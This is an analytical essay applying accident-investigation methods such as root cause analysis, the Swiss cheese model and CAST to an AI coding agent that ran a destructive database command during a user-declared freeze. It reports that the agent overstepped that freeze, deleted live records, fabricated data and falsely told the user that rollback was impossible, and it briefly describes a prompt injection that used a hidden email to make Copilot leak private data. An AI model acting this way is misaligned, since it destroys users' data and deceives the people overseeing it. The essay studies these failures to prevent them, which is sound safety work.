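Most of these systems only estimate what would have happened if a step had been different. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes how to test this directly. An investigator repeatedly reruns the agent from a chosen step, keeping everything before it unchanged and having the model generate that step again. If Replit did this and the agent ran the command in two out of a hundred repeats, the deletion was a rare event that was harmful because the database was shared, whereas ninety out of a hundred would mean that something in the prompt or the model made the command very likely.

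Replay can also give misleading results when a failure has joint causes. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. If the investigator keeps the second step wrong while varying the first, the first looks fully responsible, and vice versa. Varying both can make each look irrelevant. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore averages each step's effect over many combinations of steps, which takes many more runs.

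### Peerally's criticisms

Hospitals have used RCA for decades. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how it can go wrong. A surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. The investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with training, better documentation, a poster about double checks and a new protocol on the surgeon's responsibility. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

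The first investigation found a cause the hospital could have removed, the second lens in the room, but the listed actions mostly asked people to be more careful. Peerally and colleagues say health care investigators habitually settle for such weak measures, and cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of recommended actions. Lemkin's second code freeze was a similarly weak measure.

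They describe eight problems. One is the name, which suggests there is a single root cause. Others come from how hospitals run the investigations. Local staff do the work under a deadline (60 days in the UK and 45 in the US) without the training of professional accident investigators. They may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience" and leave out anything the organisation would find hard to change. Hospitals are confused about when to blame individuals, often fail to tell staff what an investigation found, and analyse incidents one at a time.

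The problem most relevant to agents is "many hands". Drug and equipment suppliers contribute to hospital accidents, but a hospital cannot make them change, so its investigators tend to assign the remedies to the hospital itself. Replit's customers are in much the same position. Even a very good analysis of the deletion would have given Lemkin no power over Replit's defaults or Anthropic's training.

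Peerally and colleagues would keep RCA, but they recommend professional investigators, stronger fixes that are evaluated afterwards, and analysis of many incidents together. Pooling incidents helps because a badly designed product may look like one department's local problem until it recurs in many organisations. Patient Safety Solutions' *Forget Brexit* (2016) accepts most of their criticisms but still rates RCA as probably the most important learning tool for an organisation with a good safety culture. Patient Safety Solutions' *Trolling the RCA* (2017), a response to further critical articles, insists that "The RCA is not dead". The condition about culture weakens the 2016 defence, since an organisation that already takes safety seriously would probably learn something from any method.

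Most of the eight problems concern how hospitals practise RCA, and a company could avoid them with better investigators and more time. Those wouldn't solve the problem of many hands, because they don't give a customer authority over its supplier.

### "Root cause seduction"

Leveson objects to the idea that an accident has a root cause. Her course slides, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, call this assumption "root cause seduction". It is attractive because it gives people "an illusion of control". They usually settle on an operator's error or a technical failure and fix that, but leave the management decisions behind it unchanged. The slides compare the result to whack-a-mole, because the same accident keeps happening in slightly different forms.

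An advocate of RCA can answer that this describes bad RCA. Ladkin's definition allows any number of root causes, and the Lockhart River investigators found organisational ones. Ladkin also lists Leveson's accident model, STAMP, among the techniques people use for RCA. On this view, the dispute is mostly about the word "root", and Leveson and a careful user of Accimaps would agree on much of what an investigation should cover.

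The reply answers the charge that RCA always ends in a single cause, but it is weaker against the charge that investigators overlook management. As Ladkin acknowledges, Why-Because Analysis does not sort facts into categories such as technical or organisational, so nothing in the method prompts a team to look for a management decision. Accimaps have a layer for the organisation, but investigators have to know what belongs in it, and two teams can draw different Accimaps of the same incident.

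Missing safeguards are especially easy to overlook. A complete log would show the agent's command but not the lack of an approval step, which became a candidate cause only because somebody knew that other scaffolds have one. The counterfactual test can confirm that such a safeguard would have prevented the loss, but someone has to think of it first.

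## The Swiss cheese model: find the gaps in each layer of defence

Investigators using the Swiss cheese model list every defence that should stand between a hazard and a loss, then look for the gap in each one. Starting with the defences makes a missing safeguard easier to notice.

AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US agency for healthcare research, uses the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Hospitals have conventions for marking left and right on scans. The surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and staff check that mark and the medical record again in the operating room. Any of these safeguards can fail, but the patient comes to harm only if they all fail for the same operation.

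### Layers, active failures and latent conditions

James Reason became interested in error in the early 1970s, when he was making tea while his noisy cat demanded food, and he put a spoonful of cat food in the teapot. He saw that the slip was not random, because he had been doing two similar tasks at once (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020, *Good and bad reasons*). He spent years collecting everyday errors, then turned to organisations during the 1980s, the decade of the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) attributed several such disasters to many causes acting together, each necessary but none sufficient alone. People had made some of the errors long before anyone could have recognised an emergency.

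The drawing began on a napkin in a pub in 1987. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes to represent the parts of an organisation, and Reason added the holes. Nuclear engineers already placed several barriers between a reactor and the public, a practice called defence in depth. Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air safety bureau, later suggested the comparison with cheese.

The best-known account of the model is *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors. It lists defences including alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as pilots and anaesthetists, and written procedures. All of them have weaknesses, like the holes in slices of Swiss cheese, but these holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because another slice stops the hazard. A loss happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

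Holes arise from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or system, such as slips, mistakes and breaches of procedure, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions result from earlier decisions by designers, builders, managers and the people who write procedures, and they can lie dormant for years. Some make errors more likely, such as understaffing on a ward, and others weaken a defence directly, such as an alarm too unreliable for anyone to trust. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed, because dealing with failures one at a time doesn't prevent new ones while the conditions that produce them remain.

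A latent condition can exist without anyone having made a mistake. Reason first called these conditions "latent errors" but changed the term on Wreathall's advice, because a reasonable decision can also create a weakness. Replit's shared database may be an example, since using one database makes prototypes quicker to build.

An accident can also happen without an active failure. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, cites the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, whose crews did not contribute to their loss. A diagram in Reason's 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organisational Accidents*, allows for such cases. It traces unsafe acts back to workplace and organisational conditions, and has a separate path by which those conditions weaken the defences without any error by front-line staff. Most people know only a simpler drawing from the same book, which shows slices and an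 arrow but doesn't explain where the holes come from.

### The case for using it

The main argument for the model is that it directs attention away from whoever acted last. The same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors in different people, so disciplining one nurse does little to protect the next patient. Reason acknowledges that blaming an individual is satisfying, and convenient for managers, but he cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless.

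This argument is a little weaker for agents. Reason assumes that nobody can change human nature, whereas Anthropic can retrain a language model and Replit can replace it with another. Improving the individual therefore makes more sense for an agent than for a nurse. It is still not enough, because a replacement could also make mistakes and would have had the same access to Lemkin's live records.

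The model is also easy to draw, so engineers, managers and regulators can discuss an accident over the same picture, though they may understand it differently. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a survey in which Perneger showed the drawing to health professionals who felt comfortable with it. Most knew that a slice was a barrier and a hole was a failure, but only about half read the arrow correctly, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Most thought that fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding a barrier.

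### Two methods built on the model

The drawing doesn't include a method for finding the slices and holes in a real case, so other people have built methods around it. The best known is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Shappell and Weigmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, noted that human error had played a part in 70% to 80% of aviation accidents. Yet most reporting systems were not based on a theory of error, which made it hard to use the records to choose remedies.

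HFACS sorts causes into four levels, and an investigator has to consider each one. For the Replit deletion, they might be:

- **Unsafe acts.** The agent ran `npm run db:push` during a freeze.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts.** The database appeared empty, by the agent's account, and the freeze may have dropped out of the prompt.
- **Unsafe supervision.** Nobody reviewed the command before it ran, and the agent was doing construction work on an app with live records.
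- **Organisational influences.** Replit left customers to set up separate databases by hand.

The supervision level is the hardest to fill in. An airline supervises its pilots, but it is unclear whether an agent's supervisor is the customer who gives it work or the company that runs it. Lemkin, the customer, could forbid a command but had no way to block it. Replit, which ran the agent, could have blocked the command but was not following the project. Filling in this level at least makes the investigator notice the problem.

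The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigated the Lockhart River crash, has used its own version of the model since 2002. *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) describes its five levels, of which the lower three cover individual and local matters and the upper two cover risk controls and the organisation. The bureau expanded the model's coverage of technical problems and included controls that limit the damage as well as those that prevent the accident. It also replaced the language of failure with neutral terms such as "safety factor", which means any event or condition that increases risk.

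Neutral terms are useful for describing what agents do. Larouzee and Le Coze explain that Reason divided unsafe acts into unintended errors, such as forgetting a step, and violations, in which somebody knowingly breaks a rule. Running the command was more like forgetting if the freeze was no longer in the agent's prompt, and more like a violation if it was still there, though it is doubtful whether a language model can knowingly break a rule in Reason's sense. An investigator using the Australian version can record the command as a safety factor without settling the question.

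### The Replit defences as layers

Five defences could have protected Lemkin's records.

| Layer | What it should have done | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Kept the agent from changing anything during the freeze | The agent ran the command anyway, and the platform did not enforce the freeze |
| Confirmation step | Held the command until Lemkin approved it | It existed only as a rule in replit.md |
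| Permissions | Refused a destructive command on live data | The agent had enough access to delete live records |
| Separation of environments | Confined the change to a test copy | One database served preview, testing and production |
| Backup | Restored the records afterwards | It worked, but the agent's output stated that rollback was impossible |

Lemkin wrote the instructions, but only Replit could have built a confirmation step into the scaffold or changed the agent's permissions. Most of these gaps existed before the agent ran anything. A team that began by blaming the agent would still have to explain why the next three layers did not stop it.

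Treating backups as a layer of defence lets the analysis include the false claim about rollback, which a chain of causes could not include. The claim counts as a gap in the defence against permanent loss, but the layer seems to have largely worked because Lemkin tried the rollback anyway.

The result depends on how the investigator defines the loss. If the loss is the disappearance of the records, four layers failed and the backup was never a defence against it. If the loss is the permanent destruction of the records, the incident was a near miss. An investigator should choose a definition first, because the two give very different impressions of how well Replit protected its customer.

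Some of the layers were also less separate than they look in the table. The confirmation step was only a sentence in a file, so it was another written instruction. Permissions depended on the shared database. An agent that builds an app has to be able to change its tables, so with only one database, Replit could hardly deny the agent write access to live data. The exception was during a freeze, when Replit could have withdrawn that access.

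### When several layers fail together

Suppose that an agent is about to do something destructive, and that each of four defences fails in 10% of such cases. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that in 2% of cases a shared cause makes all four fail together, while each layer's overall failure rate is still 10%. In the other 98% of cases, each layer fails independently with probability q. Since 0.02 + 0.98q must equal 0.1, q is about 0.082. The chance that all four fail becomes

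0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082⁴ ≈ 0.02004,

or about 1 in 50. This is 200 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

Testing each layer separately would show a 10% failure rate in both situations. The difference appears only in records of how the layers fail together. If the layers are independent, the second still fails 10% of the time when the first has failed. With the shared cause, the second fails 27% of the time when the first has failed, the third fails 77% of the time once two have failed, and the fourth fails 98% of the time once three have failed.

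Adding a fifth layer with the same weakness leaves the risk at about 1 in 50, while adding one that also fails 10% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, reduces it to about 1 in 500.

The percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones for Replit, but an agent's defences could share a cause. A developer might rely on a freeze, a rule that changes need permission, an instruction to display each change first and a request that the agent check its own commands. All four defences work only if the text is in the prompt and the language model interprets it correctly. If the scaffold shortens the conversation, several may be lost at once. If the model wrongly takes a database to be empty, it may treat every rule about protecting data as irrelevant, and a check by the same model will probably repeat the mistake. In its account of the deletion, the agent described the push as safe because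 the database had appeared empty, which fits this pattern. Repeating an instruction doesn't add another layer either. Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters, whatever they referred to, all depended on how the same model responded to text.

A second language model that reviews commands before they run would be more independent, but how much more depends on the information it receives. If it receives only the first model's report that the database is empty, it can't detect that the report is wrong. It is more likely to catch the error if it queries the database itself. Separate databases and restricted passwords don't depend on how a model reads a prompt. Someone can still set them up wrongly, but that mistake has little to do with whether the agent follows instructions.

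### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt HFACS and similar human-factors methods to agents. They sort causes into three groups:

- **System factors** stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data, the methods used to train it, the system prompt and the scaffold.
- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use, and include the task, the tools and the information available.
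- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They are closest to the incident, but they arise from the system and the context.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" only for an observable flaw in an agent's output or behaviour. The term doesn't imply a human-like state of mind, so it avoids the difficulty with Reason's violations. In the Replit case, the scaffold that let the command through is a system factor, and the agent's access to live records is a contextual one. Treating an apparently empty database as proof that the push was safe would be an error of understanding, because the agent drew a conclusion from too little information.

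Their main example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data. The public information shows that Copilot's scaffold did not catch the instructions, but not whether the language model mistook them for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The same uncertainty applies to Lemkin's freeze.

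Ezell and colleagues therefore spend much of their paper on the evidence that investigators need. They divide it into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The logs should cover the inputs and outputs of the language model and each part of the scaffold, including prompts, written reasoning and timestamps. The documentation should identify the exact version and recent changes, so that investigators can rerun the incident. Tool records should include any errors and the state of the tool before, during and after use.

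The logged prompt and the tool records would resolve much of the uncertainty about the Replit deletion. The model's written reasoning would also help, but Ezell and colleagues warn that such text does not always reflect how a model reached its output.

Investigators also have to request logs before they are deleted. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and stored nothing for some approved customers under special agreements. They recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation begins. Public reports could contain redacted logs, since full logs often include private information.

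The framework is more precise about agents than HFACS, but it covers less of the organisation. None of its three groups covers supervision or a company's priorities. An investigator could record that the agent had excessive access without asking why Replit had left it to customers to separate their databases. The framework also has no obvious place for what Lemkin believed about his database, because the information factors concern the information the agent had.

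### Leveson's, Dekker's and Hollnagel's criticisms

Leveson considers the Swiss cheese model a new version of the domino model, which the safety writer H. W. Heinrich published in 1931. Heinrich compared an accident to a row of dominoes that starts with a person's ancestry and social environment and ends with an injury. In a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, Leveson objects that Reason's model assumes that barriers are independent, treats an operator's unsafe act as the final event, and ignores the causes of events other than the lack of barriers to stop them.

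Hopkins replies that one falling domino is enough to knock over the next, whereas when one of Reason's slices fails, the next will normally hold. Each gap is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient. Hopkins sides with Reason and wrote the essay for a volume in his honour, but Reason's texts support this reading. At Replit, the agent's disregard of the freeze did not cause the database to be shared. The complaint about unsafe acts also doesn't apply to the 1997 diagram, which includes accidents without any.

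Leveson's point about independence is stronger. Hopkins accepts that barriers are often not independent, but says this is "not the fault of the model". Reason's theory can explain why barriers fail together, since a single management decision can weaken several of them. The popular drawing leaves out this shared cause and shows separate slices whose holes happen to line up. A team working from it could easily multiply four failure rates as if the barriers were independent and arrive at 1 in 10,000.

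Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, classes the model as "complex linear". In his view, it adds latent conditions to unsafe acts but still treats an accident as a straight path through the defences, so its users concentrate on strengthening barriers. Reason responded in a 2006 report he wrote with Hollnagel and Jean Paries for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The three deny that the model was meant to imply a sequence of causes and effects. In a passage quoted by Underwood and Waterson, they describe accidents as an "unlikely and often unforeseeable conjunction" of factors from different levels of a system. Underwood and Waterson applied the Australian version to a train derailment alongside two newer methods and concluded that it was still a viable choice.

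The same report concedes that no experiment could refute the model, and Reason says it was never meant to be scientific in that way. Investigators can describe almost any accident as a set of aligned holes after the event, so a neat diagram is not evidence that they have found the right ones.

People can also take the search for latent conditions too far. Reason himself warned in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident. Young and colleagues, in a later paper quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, worried that investigations were becoming a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when ordinary human error was sometimes the main cause. At Replit, a team that looked only at the shared database would not deal with an agent that kept breaking freezes and changing code without being asked.

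Safety writer Sidney Dekker objects that the model presents an organisation as a fixed set of separate parts, so people may repair each part without considering how the parts interact. He is also suspicious of explanations that rely on hindsight. Hopkins answers that hindsight is a problem when people use it to assign blame, but helpful for preventing the next accident, because it shows what nobody could see at the time.

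That answers the hindsight objection well, but the objection that the model is a fixed picture remains. *Hot cheese*, which proposes a more realistic replacement, acknowledges the same criticism while noting that use of the original keeps growing. *A temporal perspective for incident analysis* (Cova and Farnese, 2025) extends Reason's model to account for time in analysing the Costa Concordia disaster. At Replit, having one database was reasonable while the app was an empty prototype. It became dangerous only when Lemkin filled the database with real records, so the hole opened without anyone having to change a setting. A drawing made after the deletion would include the hole, but the investigator would still have to find out who could have noticed it opening, and what Lemkin and Replit each assumed about the database at the time.

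## CAST: find out why the controls did not work

An investigator using CAST asks who was supposed to keep Lemkin's live records safe, what each of them believed about the database, and why their controls did not work. The method relies on the accident model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson presented in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* because she thought new technology was changing how accidents happen. In STAMP, safety depends on keeping a system's behaviour within limits, and losses come from inadequate control of that behaviour, whether or not a part breaks.

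### Constraints, controllers and process models

A safety constraint is a condition that a system must meet to avoid a loss. For example, the pressure in a chemical reactor must stay below a certain level. A controller is a person, organisation or piece of software that enforces constraints on something else by giving commands and receiving feedback. Each controller has a process model, which is whatever it takes to be true of the thing it controls.

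Accidents often happen when a process model no longer matches reality. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson gives the example of a controller whose process model shows a catalyst in a reactor when nobody has added it. Such a mismatch usually occurs because feedback was wrong, late or missing. Two operators working on the same task can also have different ideas of what the system is doing.

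Controllers form a hierarchy, which Leveson calls the control structure. In a typical industry, regulators oversee companies, managers oversee operators, and operators run equipment. Each level sends commands to the level below and gets feedback from it. She uses "control" broadly to include pressure relief valves, written standards, inspections and the shared habits of a workplace.

A controller can contribute to a hazard in four ways:

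- It gives a command that leads to the hazard.
- It does not give a command that the situation requires.
- It gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops a continuing action too soon or keeps it up for too long.

In the Replit incident, the agent's database push was a harmful command. The scaffold also failed to give a necessary command, which was to hold the push until Lemkin approved it.

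### How a loss can happen with no broken part

Slides from IPA, a Japanese information technology agency, describe the loss of Schiaparelli, a European lander that crashed on Mars in 2016. The lander opened its parachute 11 km above the surface. At 3.7 km a motion sensor reached the limit of its range, and the computer calculated a negative altitude. The computer then released the parachute and switched off the thrusters, which would have been reasonable on the ground. The lander hit Mars at 300 km/h, although its designers had built it to withstand 10 km/h. All the components operated as designed, but the computer's process model was wrong.

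Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, used CAST to analyse the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, and MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces much of his analysis. Nelson wrote "None" under physical failures. The crew took off from runway 26, which was too short for the plane, believing they were on runway 22. Their chart did not show that construction had changed the taxi route. In the dark, the two runways looked alike from the crew's position, and the crew expected missing runway lights because they thought lights were out all over the airport.

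Nelson then moved up the control structure, where several organisations were each relying on another to tell the crew about the changes. The airport had faxed Comair a notice, but Comair left it out of the crew's flight papers because it trusted a recorded broadcast to include such notices. The air traffic controller did not include all of them in the broadcast. The airport authority believed that complying with federal guidelines made the airport safe enough, and expected pilots to report any confusion, but had not set up a way for them to do so.

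Most of the parts at Replit also worked. The `db:push` script changed a database, the database accepted a valid command, and the shared default behaved as Replit had designed it to. The model did not follow the freeze, which looks more like a failure, unless the instruction to freeze was no longer in its prompt.

### The five steps

Leveson describes the method in her *CAST Handbook* (2019). Software developer Joel Parker Henderson summarises its five steps in Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*:

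1. Assemble basic information. The investigator decides what the system includes, states the loss, the hazard and the safety constraints, and describes the events without blame or conclusions. Gaps in the story become questions to answer later.
2. Model the control structure as it was at the time, with its commands and feedback.
3. Analyse each component. For each controller, the investigator records how it contributed, what it took to be true and the conditions it was working in.
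4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, missing safety records, culture, economic pressure and changes over time.
5. Create an improvement programme. Recommendations go to named people with a budget and a schedule, and somebody later checks whether they worked.

The third step requires the most skill. Leveson assumes that, apart from a few sociopaths, nobody does something they think will cause an accident. The investigator therefore has to find out why an action made sense to the person at the time. Phrases like "should have" and "could have" in a draft are signs that the writer is judging with hindsight.

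An outsider can do only part of this. Leveson analysed a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in the Netherlands from the official report, and could not get much of the information she needed because the investigation was over. So she wrote down the questions that investigators using CAST would have asked. Anyone analysing the Replit deletion from public sources has to do the same.

### Step one for Replit: loss, hazard and constraints

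The loss was that Lemkin's live records disappeared, apparently until he restored them. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly machine-written entry in an incident monitor, describes the data loss as permanent. An investigator who started from that entry would look for a failed backup, but the backup seems to have worked.

The analysis below covers Lemkin and Replit but leaves out Anthropic, because so little is public about which model was running or what Anthropic had told Replit about the model's limits. This also excludes the model's training from the analysis. *Root Cause Analysis? You're Doing It Wrong*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, makes a similar choice in a CAST of a software outage. It leaves out the customer's systems because the customer probably could not improve them. That is practical, but it can hide something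 worth fixing.

The hazard was that an agent doing development work could change or delete live records without anyone's approval. Three constraints would have prevented the loss or limited it:

1. Development work must not change live records unless somebody has seen the change and approved it.
2. During a freeze, no command that changes code or data may run.
3. If something damages live records, the user must learn promptly what happened and be able to restore them.

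The second constraint covers commands as well as code because Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", in the words that Fortune quotes.

Recording which constraints held is also useful. In the Entropic Thoughts outage, a service stopped answering requests for almost two hours, but the requests succeeded when the customer's software retried them. At Replit, half of the third constraint held because Lemkin could restore the records. The other half did not, since he discovered the deletion through a failed batch job and the agent's output then stated that he could not undo it.

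### Step two: who controlled what

Replit has not published how it divides up its work, so the top of this structure is partly inference.

- Management set priorities and budgets for the platform team. It presumably received usage figures and complaints in return.
- The platform team built the scaffold and chose its tools, permissions and default database. It presumably received logs and error reports.
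- The scaffold sent the model a prompt at each step, ran the commands that the model requested and put the results in the next prompt.
- Lemkin gave the agent messages and the rules in replit.md. He saw the app itself and the agent's reports.
- The agent changed the code and the database, and received the output of each command.

The agent was a controller, but Lemkin was also trying to control it. He gave his freeze instruction only to the agent, so he had no way to enforce it. Mishra's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* lists a chat-only mode among the safeguards Replit promised. That mode would give users a stronger way to impose a freeze.

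Lemkin did have two controls that didn't depend on the agent, but he lacked correct information about both. He could have set up a separate database by hand, but he didn't know that he needed one. He could also have used the restore function, but he had read in the agent's output that it would not work.

### Step three: what each controller did and believed

The table separates the model's outputs from the scaffold, although together they make up the agent. The responsibilities in the three Replit rows (scaffold, platform team and management) are all inferred. Other inferences are marked.

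| Controller | Responsibility | Contribution | Process model | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (Lemkin) | Say what to build and when changes must stop | Put real records in an unfinished app and relied on typed rules to protect them | Did not know that the live app and the version under construction shared a database; expected a typed freeze to hold (inferred) | Used a product for people who describe software in ordinary language; learned about the data largely from the agent (inferred) |
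| Agent (the model's outputs) | Carry out requests within Lemkin's rules | Requested `npm run db:push` during a freeze and later stated that rollback was impossible | By its own account, the database was empty and the push was safe | Had write access to live data but not to Replit's internal documentation; the freeze may have dropped out of the prompt (inferred) |
| Scaffold | Build the prompt and run only permitted commands | Ran the push without Lemkin's approval | Had no setting that recorded the freeze or marked the data as live (inferred) | The freeze existed only as text, and one database served every purpose |
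| Platform team | Choose defaults and permissions that protect live data | Left customers to set up separate databases by hand | Expected customers with live data to do this, and backups to cover mistakes (inferred) | One database made apps quicker to build, as Lemkin later explained |
| Company management | Decide how safe the product must be before customers trust it with live data | Offered the product for live apps while separation was still manual (inferred to be management's decision) | Considered the remaining risk acceptable (inferred) | Wanted a simple product that would attract new users (inferred) |

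If the inferences are right, Lemkin relied on Replit to keep his data separate, and Replit relied on him to do it. This resembles the Comair crash, where each organisation expected another to warn the crew. It also explains better than carelessness does why Lemkin put real records into an unfinished app, which is reasonable for somebody who believes the agent is working on a copy.

CAST gives these beliefs a place in the analysis, whereas a chain of causes or a list of defences can easily leave them out. It also makes an investigator consider the company's management, because that row is in the table before anyone has evidence to put in it. But a full table can look better supported than it is. Almost everything about what people at Replit believed is a guess, and the guesses are really questions for the company:

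- Did anyone consider that a customer might put real records in a database that the agent could change?
- Had customers complained about broken freezes before 17 July, and who read the complaints?
- What did the scaffold record when the agent overwrote parts of the app on day four?
- Who had the authority to delay a feature until the databases were separate?

Replit could probably answer these questions in a few interviews. If the platform team had warned management about the shared database, the last two rows of the table would change completely.

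### Step four: flaws in the structure as a whole

The most serious flaw was in the feedback. Lemkin supervised the agent largely through its own reports, so one source of error could affect both the work and his knowledge of it. MintMCP, which sells tools for managing agents, notes that the problem was harder to debug because the agent's outputs differed from the real state of the system. The failed batch job helped because it did not depend on what the agent reported.

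Communication was also poor. Replit knew that the databases were shared, and Lemkin knew that the records were real. Neither fact is alarming alone, but anyone who knew both would have seen the hazard. Nothing in the public record suggests that the product prompted Lemkin to say whether his data was live, or showed him what the agent could reach.

The shared database also became more dangerous once it held real records, and nobody seems to have been responsible for noticing this. In the *CAST Handbook*, Leveson recommends writing down the assumptions behind a design and checking later whether they are still true. For Replit, one such assumption might be that a database contains only test data while an app is being built.

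The agent had made unrequested changes and fabricated data days before the deletion, and Lemkin was posting about the trial in public. A safety information system, in Leveson's terms, is the set of records and channels that should bring such warning signs to people who can act on them. It is unclear whether Replit had one that covered customers' projects. Masad contacted Lemkin only after the deletion became public.

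Economic pressure is harder to assess. Lemkin was paying for usage, and approval steps slow an agent down, so Replit may have had a financial reason to keep them rare. But losing customers' data is also expensive. Without evidence from inside the company, the role of economic pressure should remain an open question.

Other investigators might include Anthropic in the control structure, treat the scaffold as part of the platform team's work, or divide the hazard in two. Leveson wanted her accident model to give a "less subjective understanding" of why accidents happen. But Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, accept that different analysts using STPA, a method based on the same model, would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards from the same sources. They argue that the method lets others check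 these judgements. This is an advantage over five whys, where an investigator can choose the first question without explaining the choice, though investigators using CAST may still disagree.

### The Software Engineering Institute's study

The best-developed use of CAST on AI comes from the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) focused on cases in the AI Incident Database where an AI system had caused tangible harm or nearly done so. They identified 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards in 100 incidents.

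The most common losses were death or injury and property damage. They came mainly from AI systems that move, and the usual hazard was failing to keep a minimum distance from something else. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were also common. These came mainly from systems that help with social, judicial or workplace decisions, where the hazards included imposing sanctions and withholding benefits.

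Walsh and Schulker conclude that the losses and hazards are not specific to AI, although the unsafe commands, their causes and the solutions may be. The Replit deletion fits this conclusion. Developers could damage live databases from a development project long before agents existed, but a freeze that depends on how a language model responds to text is new. The list of losses is short partly because its headings are broad. Even so, a company could check a new product against 14 hazards much more easily than against 100 separate stories.

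They then did a full CAST of one incident. A health system used a machine-learning model to choose patients for a programme that gave extra care to people with complex needs. Places were limited, so the model gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile were enrolled automatically, and those above the 55th were referred for evaluation. A later analysis found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

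The engineers had trained the model on past insurance claims to predict future costs, and used cost as a substitute for medical need. Some groups use essential medical services less than they need, so their claims are low relative to how ill they are. The model underestimated their needs, and the programme left them out.

Walsh and Schulker placed hospital administrators, engineers, the algorithm and doctors in the control structure above the patients. The administrators had approved a model whose workings they could not inspect. The engineers had limited knowledge of the medical and social context and no better measure of need available. Neither group received feedback on how well the model worked once it was in use. The doctors trusted the model and showed a similar bias when they assigned patients themselves.

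At the level of the whole structure, the algorithm had a great deal of authority, and the people with relevant knowledge were not sharing it. Administrators and doctors did not understand how the model assigned scores, while the engineers lacked what the other two groups knew about patients. Walsh and Schulker made four recommendations:

- Include subject experts and diverse panels in designing and reviewing the algorithm.
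- Train the model to predict a different measure, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
- Collect and publish anonymised results, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see trends across groups.
- Try other divisions of work between people and the model, such as having it advise doctors or audit their decisions.

A team that looked only for a technical cause might have stopped at the second recommendation, because changing the measure would fix the most obvious fault. The other three recommendations would help someone notice the next fault. Walsh and Schulker are cautious about the fourth, since putting a doctor in charge helps only if the doctor doesn't share the model's bias. The same caution applies to approval steps for agents, because a user who trusts the agent may approve a harmful command.

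The care-management model was a prediction system that produced a score, and hospital rules determined what followed. Unlike an agent, it did not choose tools, run commands or report on its own work. The study therefore shows that CAST can handle a machine-learning model in the control structure, but it does not test CAST on the hardest parts of the Replit case.

### The closest published work on agents

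Nobody appears to have published a CAST or other STAMP-based analysis of an AI agent incident by early December 2026. Recent CAST reports in MIT's collection of STAMP research cover a laboratory test, the welfare of sailors during a ship's overhaul, and a helicopter that operates under exemptions from certification rules. MIT (IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015) applied CAST to a security breach at the retailer TJX, with layers for the company's management and for state and federal regulators, so data loss is not what makes agents difficult to analyze with CAST.

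Work on agents has mostly used STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards before a loss. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* bases it on the same assumption as CAST, that components can interact unsafely even if none has failed. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to an imaginary AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. Their control structure has a safety team, a software engineer and the agent, with the company's code at the bottom. As at Replit, the agent is both a controller and something that others control.

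One of their scenarios is a safety team that shuts down an agent too late. The team may see the problem but have to wait for an internal decision, or the warning may sit in a queue before anyone sees it. No component has to break in either case. Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to examine what AI developers publish about their safety arrangements. For four control actions, including pausing or restricting an AI system and reporting incidents, they found no named person or team responsible, though they acknowledge that someone inside the companies may be. An outsider doing a CAST of Replit has the same difficulty with the management row.

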